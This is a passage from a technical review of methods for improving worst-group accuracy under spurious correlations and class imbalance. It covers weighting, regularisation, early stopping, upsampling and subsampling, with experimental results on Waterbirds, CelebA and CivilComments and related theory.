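### Regularisation and early stopping

Weights regain their effect if training stops before the parameters grow too large, or if a penalty keeps them small. In the one-dimensional example, both methods limit the slope. A weight of 10 moves the threshold by 0.23 if the slope stops at 5, but by only 0.06 if it reaches 20. The size of the correction therefore depends on the stopping time or the penalty as well as on the weight. Byrd and Lipton object that neither setting has an obvious connection to the target distribution, and ask how to choose them.

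Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong L2 penalty considerably reduced the worst-group error of large upweighted models on all three datasets. The penalty did not fix the worst-group error of ERM, so the improvement came from combining the penalty with weights. Subsampling worked at most penalty strengths. The strongly regularised upweighted models no longer fitted the training data perfectly, and their average error rose. On CelebA and the artificial data, the smaller models still had the lowest worst-group error.

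In the CelebA comparison, the networks with the strong penalty used a learning rate 100 times lower than the others over the same number of epochs, so less training may account for part of their advantage. The Waterbirds models do not have this problem, because the researchers trained each of them until it converged.

A weak L2 penalty leaves the example weights with little effect. Zhai and colleagues proved that if a very wide network trained with squared loss, example weights and an L2 penalty reaches a training loss below $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In their experiment with six digits, ERM, upweighting and group DRO still ended at the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, the three methods ended at different parameters, and none fitted the data perfectly.

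### Weights that change during training

Zhai and colleagues show that, at least in linear models, the argument also applies to group DRO, even though it keeps changing its weights. Their theorems cover any method that assigns each example a weight at every step, provided that the weights settle at values above zero and the learning rate is small enough. With linearly independent inputs, all such methods reach the same solution as ERM under squared loss, and the same maximum-margin direction under logistic loss. The theorems don't cover subsampling because it gives the discarded examples a weight of zero.

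For squared loss, they extend the result to very wide networks. As the width $\tilde d$ increases, the gap between the outputs of a weighted network and an ERM network shrinks at least as fast as $\tilde d^{-1/4}$. For logistic loss, their proof for wide networks needs an L2 penalty. Without it, the parameters grow indefinitely, and the linear approximation used in the proof no longer holds.

The claim in the paper's title is broader than its theorems, which assume unlimited training and networks so wide that their internal features hardly change from their random starting values. Ordinary networks learn their features, and weights have their strongest effect early in training. The theorems therefore don't rule out that weights influence which features a network learns, and that this influence lasts after the weights have stopped affecting the final layer.

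Group balancing with carefully chosen settings can also raise worst-group accuracy well above ERM's. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested it on SpuCoSun, an image dataset with four classes and 16 groups, and chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 29.3% to 69.9% but lowered average accuracy from 96.0% to 79.1%. The 40-point gain suggests that the balanced networks did not reach the same solution as ERM.

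### Losses that make weights count again

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the exponential tail of the logistic loss, which turns a weight into a fixed shift in the margin. They replace the tail with one that falls more slowly:

$$\ell(m)=\frac{1}{\big(m-(\beta-1)\big)^{\alpha}}\quad\text{for } m\ge\beta,$$

where $\alpha>0$ sets the speed of the decline and $\beta$ the point at which the new tail begins. For large margins, a weighted example has a loss of about $w/m^\alpha$. A larger weight then calls for a margin that is larger by some factor, and growing parameters do not erase a ratio between margins. In the one-dimensional example with $\alpha=1$ and $W=10$, the best threshold for the points at 1 and 3 is about 1.48 at any large slope.

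The paper proves that gradient descent on this loss converges to the direction that minimises $\sum_i w_i/m_i^{\alpha}$, which depends on the weights and on every example. It then analyses two classes whose features cluster around different centres, with far more dimensions than examples. In this setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least one eighth on balanced test data. Training with the new loss, with $\alpha=1$ and a suitable weight, gives an error that approaches zero as the data grow.

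The suitable weight is close to the cube of the ratio between the class sizes. With ten common examples for each rare one, it is about 1,000 instead of the usual 10. Stromberg and colleagues also found that the best minority weight can exceed inverse frequency, though the models and losses differ. Wang and colleagues report that the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy, the usual form of the logistic loss, in experiments with neural networks on CelebA and an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10.

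Changing the scores inside the loss is another way to give the rare class a larger margin. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, study a loss with three adjustments for each class:

$$\omega_y\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\iota_y}\,e^{-\Delta_y\,m}\big).$$

Here $\omega_y$ is an ordinary weight, $\iota_y$ is added to the score and $\Delta_y$ multiplies it. Logit adjustment, a method by Menon and colleagues, uses the additive term and sets it from the class frequencies. With unlimited data, this choice leads to the lowest balanced error.

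In a linear model that separates the training data, however, Kini and colleagues prove that $\omega_y$ and $\iota_y$ lose their effect on the direction that minimises the loss as the limit on the parameters' size rises. The additive term $\iota_y$ multiplies the tail of the loss by $e^{\iota_y}$, so its effect fades in the same way as a weight's. The multipliers still have an effect, making the rare class's margin $\Delta_{\text{common}}/\Delta_{\text{rare}}$ times as large as the common class's. In the one-dimensional example, a ratio of 3 puts the threshold at 1.5, which is 1.5 from the rare point at 3 and 0.5 from the common point at 1. Deleting the point at 1 would give the same threshold, but using the multipliers keeps all the data.

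Multipliers initially reduce a rare class's influence on training. The class needs a small multiplier to end up with a large margin, but when all scores are zero, a multiplier acts on the gradient exactly like a weight of the same size. Additive terms can offset this early harm, so Kini and colleagues recommend using both. They also define a version with separate adjustments for each group, which extends the method from rare labels to spurious correlations. The theory does not determine the multipliers, so they are additional settings to tune.

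### Do pretrained models reach this limit?

Whether a model fits every training example depends on the amount of data and the length of training as well as the model's size. Byrd and Lipton tested BERT, a pretrained language model, on deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. People usually train BERT on a new task for three or four epochs. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs that it labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle. A training run of the usual length would therefore have ended while the weights still affected the model's predictions. Byrd and Lipton used one small dataset for this test and left out the weight decay normally used to train BERT.

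Large language models are even further from interpolation during pretraining. The same opening words can have many continuations, so a model cannot predict every next word with certainty unless it memorises the text. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 20 tokens per parameter, and doubling the weight on mathematics clearly changed the models' results.

A large network trained on a small labelled dataset such as Waterbirds can fit every image. Training accuracy by group shows whether a model has done so. If accuracy is below 100% in any group, the model is still making errors, and weights can move them from one group to another. If it is 100% in every group, further training mostly enlarges the margins, and the weights gradually lose influence.

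## Repeated minority examples and the decline of accuracy in long training

On the Waterbirds dataset, group-balanced upsampling shows a network each of the 56 photographs of a waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each photograph of a landbird on land. Longer training gives the network more chances to memorise those 56 images. Worst-group accuracy on new images often peaks early and then falls.

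### How often upsampling repeats an image

Suppose upsampling makes $k$ draws, with replacement, from a group of $N$ images. One draw misses a given image with probability $1-1/N$, so all $k$ draws miss it with probability $(1-1/N)^k$. The expected number of distinct images drawn is therefore

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\frac1N\right)^k\right)\approx N\left(1-e^{-k/N}\right).$$

For CelebA, count an epoch as 162,770 draws, the size of the training set. Each of the four groups then gets about 40,700 draws per epoch:

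| CelebA group | Images | Draws per image in one epoch | Share seen after one epoch | Share seen after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not blond, female | 71,629 | 0.57 | 43% | 82% |
| Not blond, male | 66,874 | 0.61 | 46% | 84% |
| Blond, female | 22,880 | 1.8 | 83% | 99.5% |
| Blond, male | 1,387 | 29 | 100% | 100% |

After one epoch, the network has seen each blond man about 29 times but has seen fewer than half of the people without blond hair.

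Idrissi and colleagues use this formula to argue that upsampling with early stopping amounts to subsampling. They write that their best upsampled CelebA network stops after three epochs, when it has seen only 44% of the majority examples. But with the two non-blond groups pooled, the formula gives 44% after one epoch and 83% after three.

Their paper does not define an epoch, so a shorter epoch could explain the difference. Their running times make that unlikely, because an epoch of group-balanced upsampling took a median of 33 minutes, close to the 39 for ERM, while an epoch of subsampling took 5. Their table of best settings also lists 6.2 epochs for this network rather than three, and by then it would have trained on about 97% of the non-blond images.

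Even 44% would be far more than the roughly 2% of non-blond images that subsampling keeps. Upsampling would draw that few only if training stopped after 3% of an epoch, when it would have drawn each image of a blond man about once. On Waterbirds, their best upsampled network stopped training after three epochs. By then it would have been trained on 64% of the landbirds on land, compared with the 1.6% that subsampling keeps.

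The number of repeats does not explain the difference between the schemes either. Idrissi and colleagues found that subsampled networks stayed fairly stable in long training, especially on Waterbirds, while upsampled ones peaked early and then declined. Yet the best subsampled Waterbirds network saw each of its 224 images 175 times, once per epoch, while the best upsampled one saw each waterbird on land only about 64 times.

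A more likely explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise few examples, as Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under upsampling, only 240 of the 4,795 distinct images are exceptions to the background pattern, but in a group-balanced subset half of the images are.

### Collapse in long training

LaBonte and colleagues studied this decline in networks trained with class balancing. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 Base, a pretrained image network with 88 million parameters, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT Base, which has 109 million parameters, on CivilComments. They trained for 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 20 on the other two datasets, with standard settings and no early stopping. The training loss fell to about 0.0001 on Waterbirds and 0.001 on the other two. On CelebA, this took about three times as many steps as usual.

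LaBonte and colleagues report that on CelebA and CivilComments, where the classes are most unequal, both upsampling and upweighting first raised worst-group accuracy and then lost the gain, which they call a "catastrophic collapse". By the end of training, neither method did better than ERM. This agrees with the maximum-margin argument, in which weights eventually lose their effect. The collapse on CelebA also occurred in two other families of image networks, ResNet and Swin Transformer.

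LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfit the minority group within the rarer class, such as blond men. Over 20 epochs, class-balanced upsampling draws each blond person about 67 times and each non-blond person about 12 times. But accuracy also collapses with upweighting, which shows every image equally often, so the extra repetition cannot be necessary, and a large weight on a few examples seems to be enough.

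Class balancing also gives blond men and blond women the same weight, so the weight alone does not explain why the men fare worse. The network has 22,880 varied examples of blond women to learn from, and the usual link between gender and hair colour helps it classify them. It has only 1,387 examples of blond men, who contradict that link, so it may be more likely to memorise them. This explanation is plausible, but LaBonte and colleagues did not test it directly.

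Having group labels does not prevent the decline in accuracy. Hill and colleagues repeated the comparison with group balancing, using ResNet-50 for images and BERT Base for text. Accuracy again collapsed with both upsampling and upweighting on CelebA and CivilComments. With upweighting, it also collapsed on MultiNLI and declined slightly on Waterbirds.

Hill and colleagues suggest that upweighting puts too much weight on noisy minority examples in MultiNLI. However, upsampling gives those examples the same expected influence, and its accuracy did not collapse on that dataset. Upweighting's noisier gradients could explain the difference, since the rarest MultiNLI group has a weight of 22.6, but this is also untested.

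The collapse may be largely confined to the final layer. Hill and colleagues took a poorly performing network trained on CelebA with upweighting and refitted only that layer on class-balanced held-out data. Worst-group accuracy returned to about the level of the best class-balanced network, so the poorly performing network evidently still had the features needed to recognise blond men.

### When class-balanced subsampling helps and when it hurts

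Class-balanced subsampling ignores the groups, so its effect depends on which class contains the rare ones.

| Group | Before | After class-balanced subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 (73.0%) | 1,057 (47.5%) |
| Landbird on water | 184 (3.8%) | 56 (2.5%) |
| Waterbird on land | 56 (1.2%) | 56 (2.5%) |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 (22.0%) | 1,057 (47.5%) |
| Not blond, female | 71,629 (44.0%) | 12,550 (25.9%) |
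| Not blond, male | 66,874 (41.1%) | 11,717 (24.1%) |
| Blond, female | 22,880 (14.1%) | 22,880 (47.1%) |
| Blond, male | 1,387 (0.9%) | 1,387 (2.9%) |

In CelebA, the only small group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, so subsampling keeps all of them and more than triples their share of the data. Among men, the ratio of non-blond to blond falls from 48:1 to about 8:1. LaBonte and colleagues found that, of all the class-balancing methods they tried, subsampling gave the best worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 74.1%.

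Waterbirds has a small group in each class. Subsampling the landbirds by a factor of 3.3 leaves about 56 of the 184 images of landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy falls. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to the group's smaller share of the data. But class-balanced upsampling and upweighting also reduce that share to 2.5%, and they do much less harm. Unlike them, subsampling discards 128 of the group's images.

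The lost images are not the whole explanation either. Group-balanced subsampling also leaves just 56 landbirds on water, yet Hill and colleagues found that it performs well on Waterbirds. Unlike class-balanced subsampling, it cuts the landbirds on land to 56 as well. Class-balanced subsampling keeps 1,057 of them, so the background still predicts the bird with 95% accuracy, as it did before, while the network has only 112 exceptions to learn from instead of 240.

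Idrissi and colleagues advise against class-balanced subsampling in general, partly because random deletion may remove most of a small group. LaBonte and colleagues advise against it specifically when the larger class contains a small minority group, and the group counts support this narrower advice. Following this advice without group labels requires at least a rough idea of how the attribute is distributed within each class.

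### Mixture balancing

LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise between subsampling and upsampling, which they call *mixture balancing*:

1. Choose a class ratio $r:1$ between 1:1 and the ratio in the original data.
2. Discard random examples from the larger class until the classes have that ratio, and keep the resulting subset fixed.
3. Train on the subset with class-balanced upsampling.

Setting the majority-to-minority ratio $r$ to 1 gives ordinary subsampling, and keeping the original ratio gives ordinary upsampling. On Waterbirds, $r=2$ keeps all 1,113 waterbirds and 2,226 landbirds, about 111 of which are on water. Each waterbird then appears twice as often as each landbird, instead of 3.3 times as often. On CivilComments, $r=3$ keeps 91,545 of the 238,523 non-toxic comments, and each toxic comment appears 3 times as often as each non-toxic one, instead of 7.8 times.

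The best mixtures beat subsampling, upsampling and upweighting on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% at a 2:1 ratio, and on CivilComments, with 77.6% at 3:1. On CelebA, the mixture did not beat subsampling, but it made the collapse much milder.

The gain on Waterbirds is small, 1.2 points over the 79.9% that upsampling alone reached. If waterbirds on land are the worst group, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, because the test set has only 642 images of them. LaBonte and colleagues also averaged over only three training runs.

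To test whether discarding data was necessary, LaBonte and colleagues compared mixture balancing with a version that kept the whole dataset and drew the classes at a ratio of $r:1$. On Waterbirds at $r=2$, this version draws each waterbird only 1.65 times as often as each landbird, so it repeats the rarer class less than the mixture does. It still did worse, which they attributed to the remaining class imbalance. Lower repetition therefore doesn't make up for unbalanced batches. Discarding some data first allows balanced batches with less repetition than balancing the full dataset would require.

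Deep feature reweighting has a similar aim. It averages models trained on ten balanced subsets, which uses more of the common examples without repeating the rare ones more often within any subset. But averaging the parameters of separately trained nonlinear networks does not generally work, and training ten large networks takes a lot of compute. Mixture balancing needs only one training run for each ratio.

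Groups within a class still differ after class balancing. LaBonte and colleagues measured how widely each group's internal features spread in the direction in which they vary most. Within each class, the minority group's features spread at least as widely as the majority's in every case except one training run on CelebA. The class whose groups differed most in spread usually also had the largest accuracy gap between them. This is only a correlation, so the wider spread may or may not cause the errors.

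### Larger pretrained models

Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that larger networks trained with upweighting had lower worst-group accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues, however, found that larger pretrained networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy when trained with the best class-balancing method for each dataset. They tested six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 to 88 million parameters, and five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 to 109 million. The gains reached 12 points among models that fitted all their training data and 40 points among those that did not.

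Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, reports that with mixture balancing on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.2% for the smallest ConvNeXt-V2 to 81.1% for the largest. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models did no better than smaller ones or did worse. According to Zhang, the loss on unbalanced data can exceed 10%.

Once the models were large enough to fit every training example (the point of interpolation), accuracy kept improving on Waterbirds and CelebA but fell slightly on CivilComments. No size of BERT fitted all of MultiNLI, and larger versions did much better there.

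Pham and colleagues had found earlier that increasing the size of pretrained models did not harm the worst group, but they did not balance the classes. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated the ResNet experiments with class balancing, increasing model size helped much more on Waterbirds. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but did not change the trend with size. These comparisons can't separate the effect of size from that of pretraining, because a larger pretrained model usually starts with better features. That may explain part of the disagreement with Sagawa and colleagues, whose CelebA networks varied in width and whose Waterbirds models used fixed features.

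### Is early stopping enough?

Early stopping works if training ends after the network has learned from the minority examples but before it has overfitted. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) uses a small model to show why weights help most at the start of training. The model replaces a network's features with a freely adjustable vector for each training example, fits the labels with squared loss, and has equal numbers of common and rare classes.

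In this model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the label data. If each common class has $R$ times as many examples as each rare one, ERM takes $\sqrt R$ times as long to distinguish the rare classes from one another as it does the common ones. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency make these times equal. By the same formula, full inverse-frequency weights would make the network learn the distinctions between rare classes $\sqrt R$ times faster than those between common ones, though it eventually fits the same labels in all three cases.

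Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw a similar pattern in a small network trained on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under ERM, the network learned to separate the common digits from each other by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weighted training, it had improved on all three distinctions by step 70.

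The theory explains why the benefit comes early, but not why test accuracy later collapses. It describes only the training examples and does not model a spurious attribute.

Early stopping helps in practice. Idrissi and colleagues compared their best networks with those they obtained using weak weight decay and no early stopping. With these changes, worst-group accuracy averaged over four datasets fell by 12 points for group-balanced upsampling, 9.4 for ERM and 1.5 for group-balanced subsampling, so sensitivity to long training is not unique to upsampling. Because the comparison changes both settings at once, early stopping accounts for only part of each difference.

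The best time to stop training is hard to predict. Among the five best settings for group-balanced upsampling on Waterbirds, the best epoch averaged 89, with a standard deviation of 101. No fixed number of epochs would suit them all, so choosing when to stop requires monitoring worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings and stopping points by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 17.2 points for group-balanced upsampling and 13.1 for class-balanced upsampling. It fell by 10.4 points for group-balanced subsampling, which therefore also needs group-labelled validation data, though more for choosing other settings than for choosing when to stop.

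This requirement weakens the main advantage of class balancing, which is that it needs no attribute annotations. Annotating a validation set takes much less work than annotating a training set, but the validation set must contain enough minority examples. CelebA's has only 182 blond men, about as many as its test set, and choosing the best of many checkpoints on so few images will often select one that scored well by chance.

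Worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy over the labels, needs no group annotations. In experiments by LaBonte and colleagues, selecting by worst-class accuracy gave the same balancing method and mixture ratio as selecting by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. Selecting by a second score that needs no group annotations gave the same result on two datasets, but on Waterbirds it led to upsampling and a loss of 1.2 points. However, these tests did not compare stopping points.

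Worst-class accuracy might not reveal a collapse in accuracy on blond men in CelebA. They make up only 6% of the blond people in the validation set, so a 30-point fall in accuracy on them would lower accuracy on the whole class by less than 2 points. Worst-class accuracy should work better on CivilComments, where comments that mention no identity make up 42% of the toxic ones.

Data augmentation, which alters images slightly each time they appear in training, makes exact repetition less common. LaBonte and colleagues used random flips and crops on CelebA, but accuracy still collapsed with both upsampling and upweighting. A cropped or mirrored photograph shows the same person, so it adds much less variety than a new photograph of a blond man would. Stronger augmentation might help more, but they did not test it.

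## What subsampling discards and when the loss is small

Subsampling avoids the repetition of upsampling, but it discards most of the training set. It keeps 4.7% of Waterbirds, 3.4% of CelebA, 4.4% of MultiNLI and 18.9% of CivilComments. The share is largest for CivilComments because its smallest group is 4.7% of the data, compared with about 1% in the other three datasets.

The smallest group sets the size of the subset. If half of the 56 waterbirds on land were missing, the Waterbirds subset would shrink from 224 images to 112, and if they were all missing, it would be empty.

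Splitting the data into more groups usually makes this worse. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, list group sizes for versions of UrbanCars with 8,000 images each, where the label is whether a car is urban or country. When the background is the only spurious attribute, there are four groups, the smallest has 200 images, and subsampling keeps 800. When a second object in the picture is also a spurious attribute, there are eight groups, the smallest has 10 images, and subsampling keeps 80. Each attribute fails to match the label in 5% of the images, so adding the second one doubles the number of groups but divides the size of the smallest by 20.

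### The luck of the draw

Subsampling also adds randomness, because training depends on which examples happen to survive. For a group with $n_g$ examples, of which $m$ remain, the variance of the average loss of a fixed classifier splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\sigma_g^2}{m}=\underbrace{\frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}}_{\text{which examples were collected}}+\underbrace{\sigma_g^2\left(\frac1m-\frac1{n_g}\right)}_{\text{which examples were kept}}.$$

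If the loss has the same variance in every Waterbirds group, the random choice of which images to keep accounts for about two thirds of the variance of the balanced loss. Two independent subsets share on average only 77 of their 224 images, including all 56 waterbirds on land but only about one landbird on land. Averaging over several subsets reduces the part of the variance that comes from this random choice.

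In practice, the choice of subset seems to have little effect on worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues ran each setting five times, and their standard deviations include variation from the choice of subset. With group balancing, the standard deviation on Waterbirds was 1.1 points for subsampling and 1.6 for upsampling. On CelebA, it was 2.3 for subsampling and 1.8 for upsampling. Subsampling also varied slightly less on the two text datasets. A standard deviation from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so these figures don't show that subsampling is more stable, but they give no sign that it is much less stable. One reason may be that every subset contains the whole smallest group, which is often the group with the lowest accuracy.

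### How extreme points move the boundary

Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020, using large networks, that discarding data can also improve the classifier. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. Standard learning theory bounds the error of the worst classifier that fits the training data. With fewer examples, more classifiers fit, so this bound can only get worse. The paper therefore studies the one classifier that long training approaches, the maximum-margin separator.

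Their analysis assumes that a linear classifier can separate the training set. In the simplest case, there is one feature and the two classes have the same symmetric distribution around different centres. The majority class has $p$ examples around $-\mu$, and the minority class has $m$ examples around $\mu$. By symmetry, the threshold with the lowest worst-class error is zero.

The maximum-margin threshold, halfway between the nearest opposing points, depends on how far each sample reaches into its tail. Let $U(n)$ be the distance above the centre that a single example exceeds with probability $1/n$, which is roughly where the largest of $n$ examples falls. The nearest opposing points are then at about $-\mu+U(p)$ and $\mu-U(m)$, and their midpoint is

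$$\theta\approx\frac{U(p)-U(m)}{2}.$$

A larger sample usually contains a more extreme point, so the threshold shifts towards the minority. Subsampling leaves $m$ points in each class, so the typical extremes are equal and the threshold returns to zero on average.

The size of the shift depends on the shape of the distribution. Here are the values for 10,000 majority points and 100 minority points, in standard deviations:

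| Distribution | Typical extreme of 10,000 | Typical extreme of 100 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double exponential | 6.02 | 2.77 | 1.63 |
| Gaussian | 3.72 | 2.33 | 0.70 |
| Uniform | 1.73 | 1.70 | 0.02 |

In the Gaussian case, subsampling removes a shift of 0.70 in the threshold and adds little variance. The threshold varies from sample to sample by about 0.26 with the full data and about 0.30 with the subsampled data.

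The uniform distribution has no tail, so 100 points reach almost to its edge. If the two classes touch at zero and each is one unit wide, the worst-class error with these sample sizes averages about 0.5% with or without subsampling. The theorem for such bounded distributions shows only that ERM does at least as well as subsampling with a probability of at least about one in sixteen.

The theorems of Chaudhuri and colleagues cover only bounded distributions and those with moderate tails, such as the Gaussian and exponential. Although they use the term "heavy tails", they do not analyse distributions with much heavier tails, such as the Pareto.

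The errors in the Gaussian case are also very small, because the classes must be far apart for the training data to be separable. In the theorem, each centre is slightly more than $U(p)$ from zero. With $\mu=3.72$, the minority's error is about 0.13% at the shifted threshold and 0.01% at zero. The ratio is large, but both errors are far below the 40% that Sagawa and colleagues found on the worst Waterbirds group.

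The theorem also does not guarantee a shift in this example. Its lower bound on the shift is $\frac12(U(p)-U(m))(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ measures the random variation of the extremes relative to the gap between them. At 90% confidence, $\lambda$ is about 1 here, so the bound is close to zero. It becomes useful when the imbalance is larger.

### Groups instead of classes

With a spurious attribute, the imbalance tilts the boundary instead of shifting it. Chaudhuri and colleagues place four groups in a plane. Each group's centre has horizontal coordinate $+\mu$ or $-\mu$, depending on the label, and vertical coordinate $+\psi$ or $-\psi$, depending on the attribute. The two groups in which label and attribute agree have $p$ points each, and the other two have $m$ each.

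Each cloud of points roughly fills a disc, with a radius of $U(p)$ for a majority group and $U(m)$ for a minority group. Within a label, the centres are $2\psi$ apart. If

$$U(p)-U(m)>2\psi,$$

the majority disc contains the whole minority disc. The minority points then have no influence on the maximum-margin boundary, which is the one that would separate the two majority groups alone. Its weights on the label's coordinate and the attribute's coordinate are in the ratio $\mu:\psi$. Subsampling makes the discs equal in size, and the symmetric boundary uses only the label's coordinate. For uniform data, the difference in radius vanishes as the sample grows, so ERM finds that boundary without any balancing.

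This tilt can only be slight, because the condition requires the spurious centres to be close together while separability requires the labels to be far apart. Chaudhuri and colleagues give a Gaussian example in which $m$ is a power of $p$. When $m=\sqrt p$, for example with $m=100$ and $p=10{,}000$ points, their condition limits the spurious weight to 12% of the core weight. A tilt of that size brings the centre of a minority group only about 2% closer to the boundary. Subsampling provably lowers worst-group error in this model, but the effect is far too small to explain why a network would rely heavily on the background. The effect is larger in Sagawa and colleagues' memorisation argument because the spurious feature there is much less noisy than the core feature.

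### Tests on Waterbirds and CelebA

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested whether discarding data also helps when real images have only a few features. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, retrained the last layer of one version on a group-balanced subset, and compared it with the original fine-tuned network. They then repeated the comparison using only the four directions that account for about 99% of the variance in the network's 2,048 features.

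| Worst-group accuracy | Full training set | Balanced subset for the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all features | 63% | 88% |
| Waterbirds, four features | 66% | 89% |
| CelebA, all features | 36% | 83% |
| CelebA, four features | 40% | 83% |

The gain was almost the same with four features, so it does not depend on the final layer having thousands of dimensions with which to memorise individual images. But the experiment did not include an upweighted last layer, so it shows the benefit of balancing the groups rather than of discarding data.

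The evidence on tails is weaker. Chaudhuri and colleagues plotted each group along its leading features, and the distributions did not look uniform. That fits the theory, but few real measurements would look uniform, and the plots do not show that extreme points determined the boundary. The paper claims only that the effect "might contribute" to the success of subsampling.

### A limit set by the minority group

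In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) determine how much any method could gain, in the worst case, from the discarded examples. Their test distribution gives the majority and minority equal probability. They measure *excess risk*, the amount by which a classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible error, and ask how small the best method can make it on the distribution that is hardest for that method.

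In their first setting, the groups are two classes described by one feature between 0 and 1. The only assumption about each class's density is that it changes smoothly, with a slope no steeper than 1. With $n_{\min}$ minority examples, every method has an excess risk of at least

$$\frac{1}{600\,n_{\min}^{1/3}}$$

on some distribution of this kind. Halving the bound takes eight times as many minority examples. The number of majority examples does not appear in it, so even an unlimited supply would not bring the bound to zero.

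The proof constructs a problem that is too hard for the available minority data:

1. Divide the feature's range into $K$ equal intervals. Within each one, let each class's density lean slightly to the left, lean slightly to the right or stay flat. The limit on the slope keeps these bumps to a height of about $1/K$.
2. The best label at any point is the class with the higher density there, so a classifier needs to know which way both densities lean.
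3. Detecting a bump of relative size $1/K$ takes about $K^2$ examples, and each interval contains only about $n_{\min}/K$ minority examples.
4. Choose $K\approx n_{\min}^{1/3}$, so that these two numbers are about equal. The minority data then leave the direction uncertain, and the wrong guesses add an error proportional to $1/K$.

Majority examples can reveal the majority's density exactly, but the comparison in step 2 still requires the minority's.

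Subsampling matches this rate. Chatterji and colleagues analyse a simple classifier that balances the groups by discarding examples, divides the range into $K \approx n_{\min}^{1/3}$ bins, and predicts the more common label in each. The width of the bins adds an error of about $1/K$ because it blurs the densities, and the limited number of examples in each bin adds about $\sqrt{K/n_{\min}}$. Both terms are then proportional to $n_{\min}^{-1/3}$. Therefore, no method can improve on subsampling by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

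Weighting can still do better than subsampling within that constant factor. In each bin, the vote compares two estimated densities. Subsampling estimates each from $n_{\min}$ examples, whereas a weighted vote can use all the majority examples, which makes the majority estimate almost exact. This cuts the variance of the comparison by up to half without changing the rate. Minimax optimality therefore limits the loss from discarding data, but it doesn't imply that subsampling beats the other schemes.

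The bound also does not predict the error on a real dataset. For the 56 waterbirds on land, it comes to 0.04 percentage points. The one-dimensional rate is optimistic for images under the same assumptions. With $d$ features, the same argument uses $K^d cells$ that need $K^2$ examples each, so halving the error takes $2^{d+2}$ times as much minority data, or 64 times for four features. Networks can learn from small groups only because real images have much more structure than smoothness.

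### When the groups overlap

In the second setting, the groups differ in how often each input occurs, but a given input has the same label probabilities in both. Majority examples now help wherever the two groups contain similar inputs. Chatterji and colleagues measure this by the *overlap* $\tau$, which is 0 if the groups have no inputs in common and 1 if their distributions are identical. With $n_{\text{maj}}$ majority examples, the lower bound becomes

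$$\frac{1}{200\,\big(n_{\min}(2-\tau)+n_{\text{maj}}\,\tau\big)^{1/3}}.$$

For 10,000 majority and 100 minority examples, the sum in the brackets is 200 with no overlap, 299 with 1% overlap, 1,190 with 10% and 10,100 with complete overlap. Going from no overlap to 10% lowers the bound by 45%. The guarantee for subsampling does not improve with overlap, because the discarded examples can't contribute. Subsampling is provably close to optimal only when the overlap is small compared with $n_{\min}/n_{\text{maj}}$.

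Chatterji and colleagues argue that real groups rarely overlap enough for majority data to help, but their setting fits the benchmarks only roughly. In Waterbirds, every group contains a single label, so the same input cannot have the same label probabilities in two groups with different labels. The setting fits better if the groups are merged into two sets, 4,555 images whose background suits the bird and 240 whose background does not. No image belongs to both sets, so the overlap is zero and, under the theorem, the 4,555 common images do not help.

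But the overlap depends on how the classifier represents the images. Landbirds make up 76.8% of matching images and 76.7% of mismatched ones, so if a network's features described only the bird, the two sets would look nearly the same, and the common images would be almost as useful as the rare ones. The worst case excludes this possibility because it assumes that the groups are connected only through smoothness.

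However, training on unbalanced data might not produce such features. A pretrained network already has some of them, so the majority images are more informative but less necessary.

### Adding cats or dogs

Chatterji and colleagues used the cat and dog images in CIFAR-10 to test the role of minority examples. They began with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, using 80% of the images for training and the rest for validation, and then added cats only, dogs only, or both in a ratio of 5:1. They trained the networks with upweighting and early stopping and tested them on 1,000 images of each animal.

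Adding dogs, the minority class, raised accuracy by about 6 points. Adding cats brought little or no gain and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both beat adding dogs alone by less than 2 points. The pattern was similar for a loss with class-specific margins, group DRO and another loss that emphasises hard examples.

This supports the claim that minority examples matter most, but the design mixes two effects. Extra examples of either animal provide information, while also changing the imbalance: dogs reduce it and cats increase it. Weights should correct for the imbalance, but the drop in accuracy suggests they may do so imperfectly, so the cats might be more useful than the results imply. The experiment did not include subsampling, so it does not measure how discarding the cats would have affected accuracy.

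### Where majority data should help

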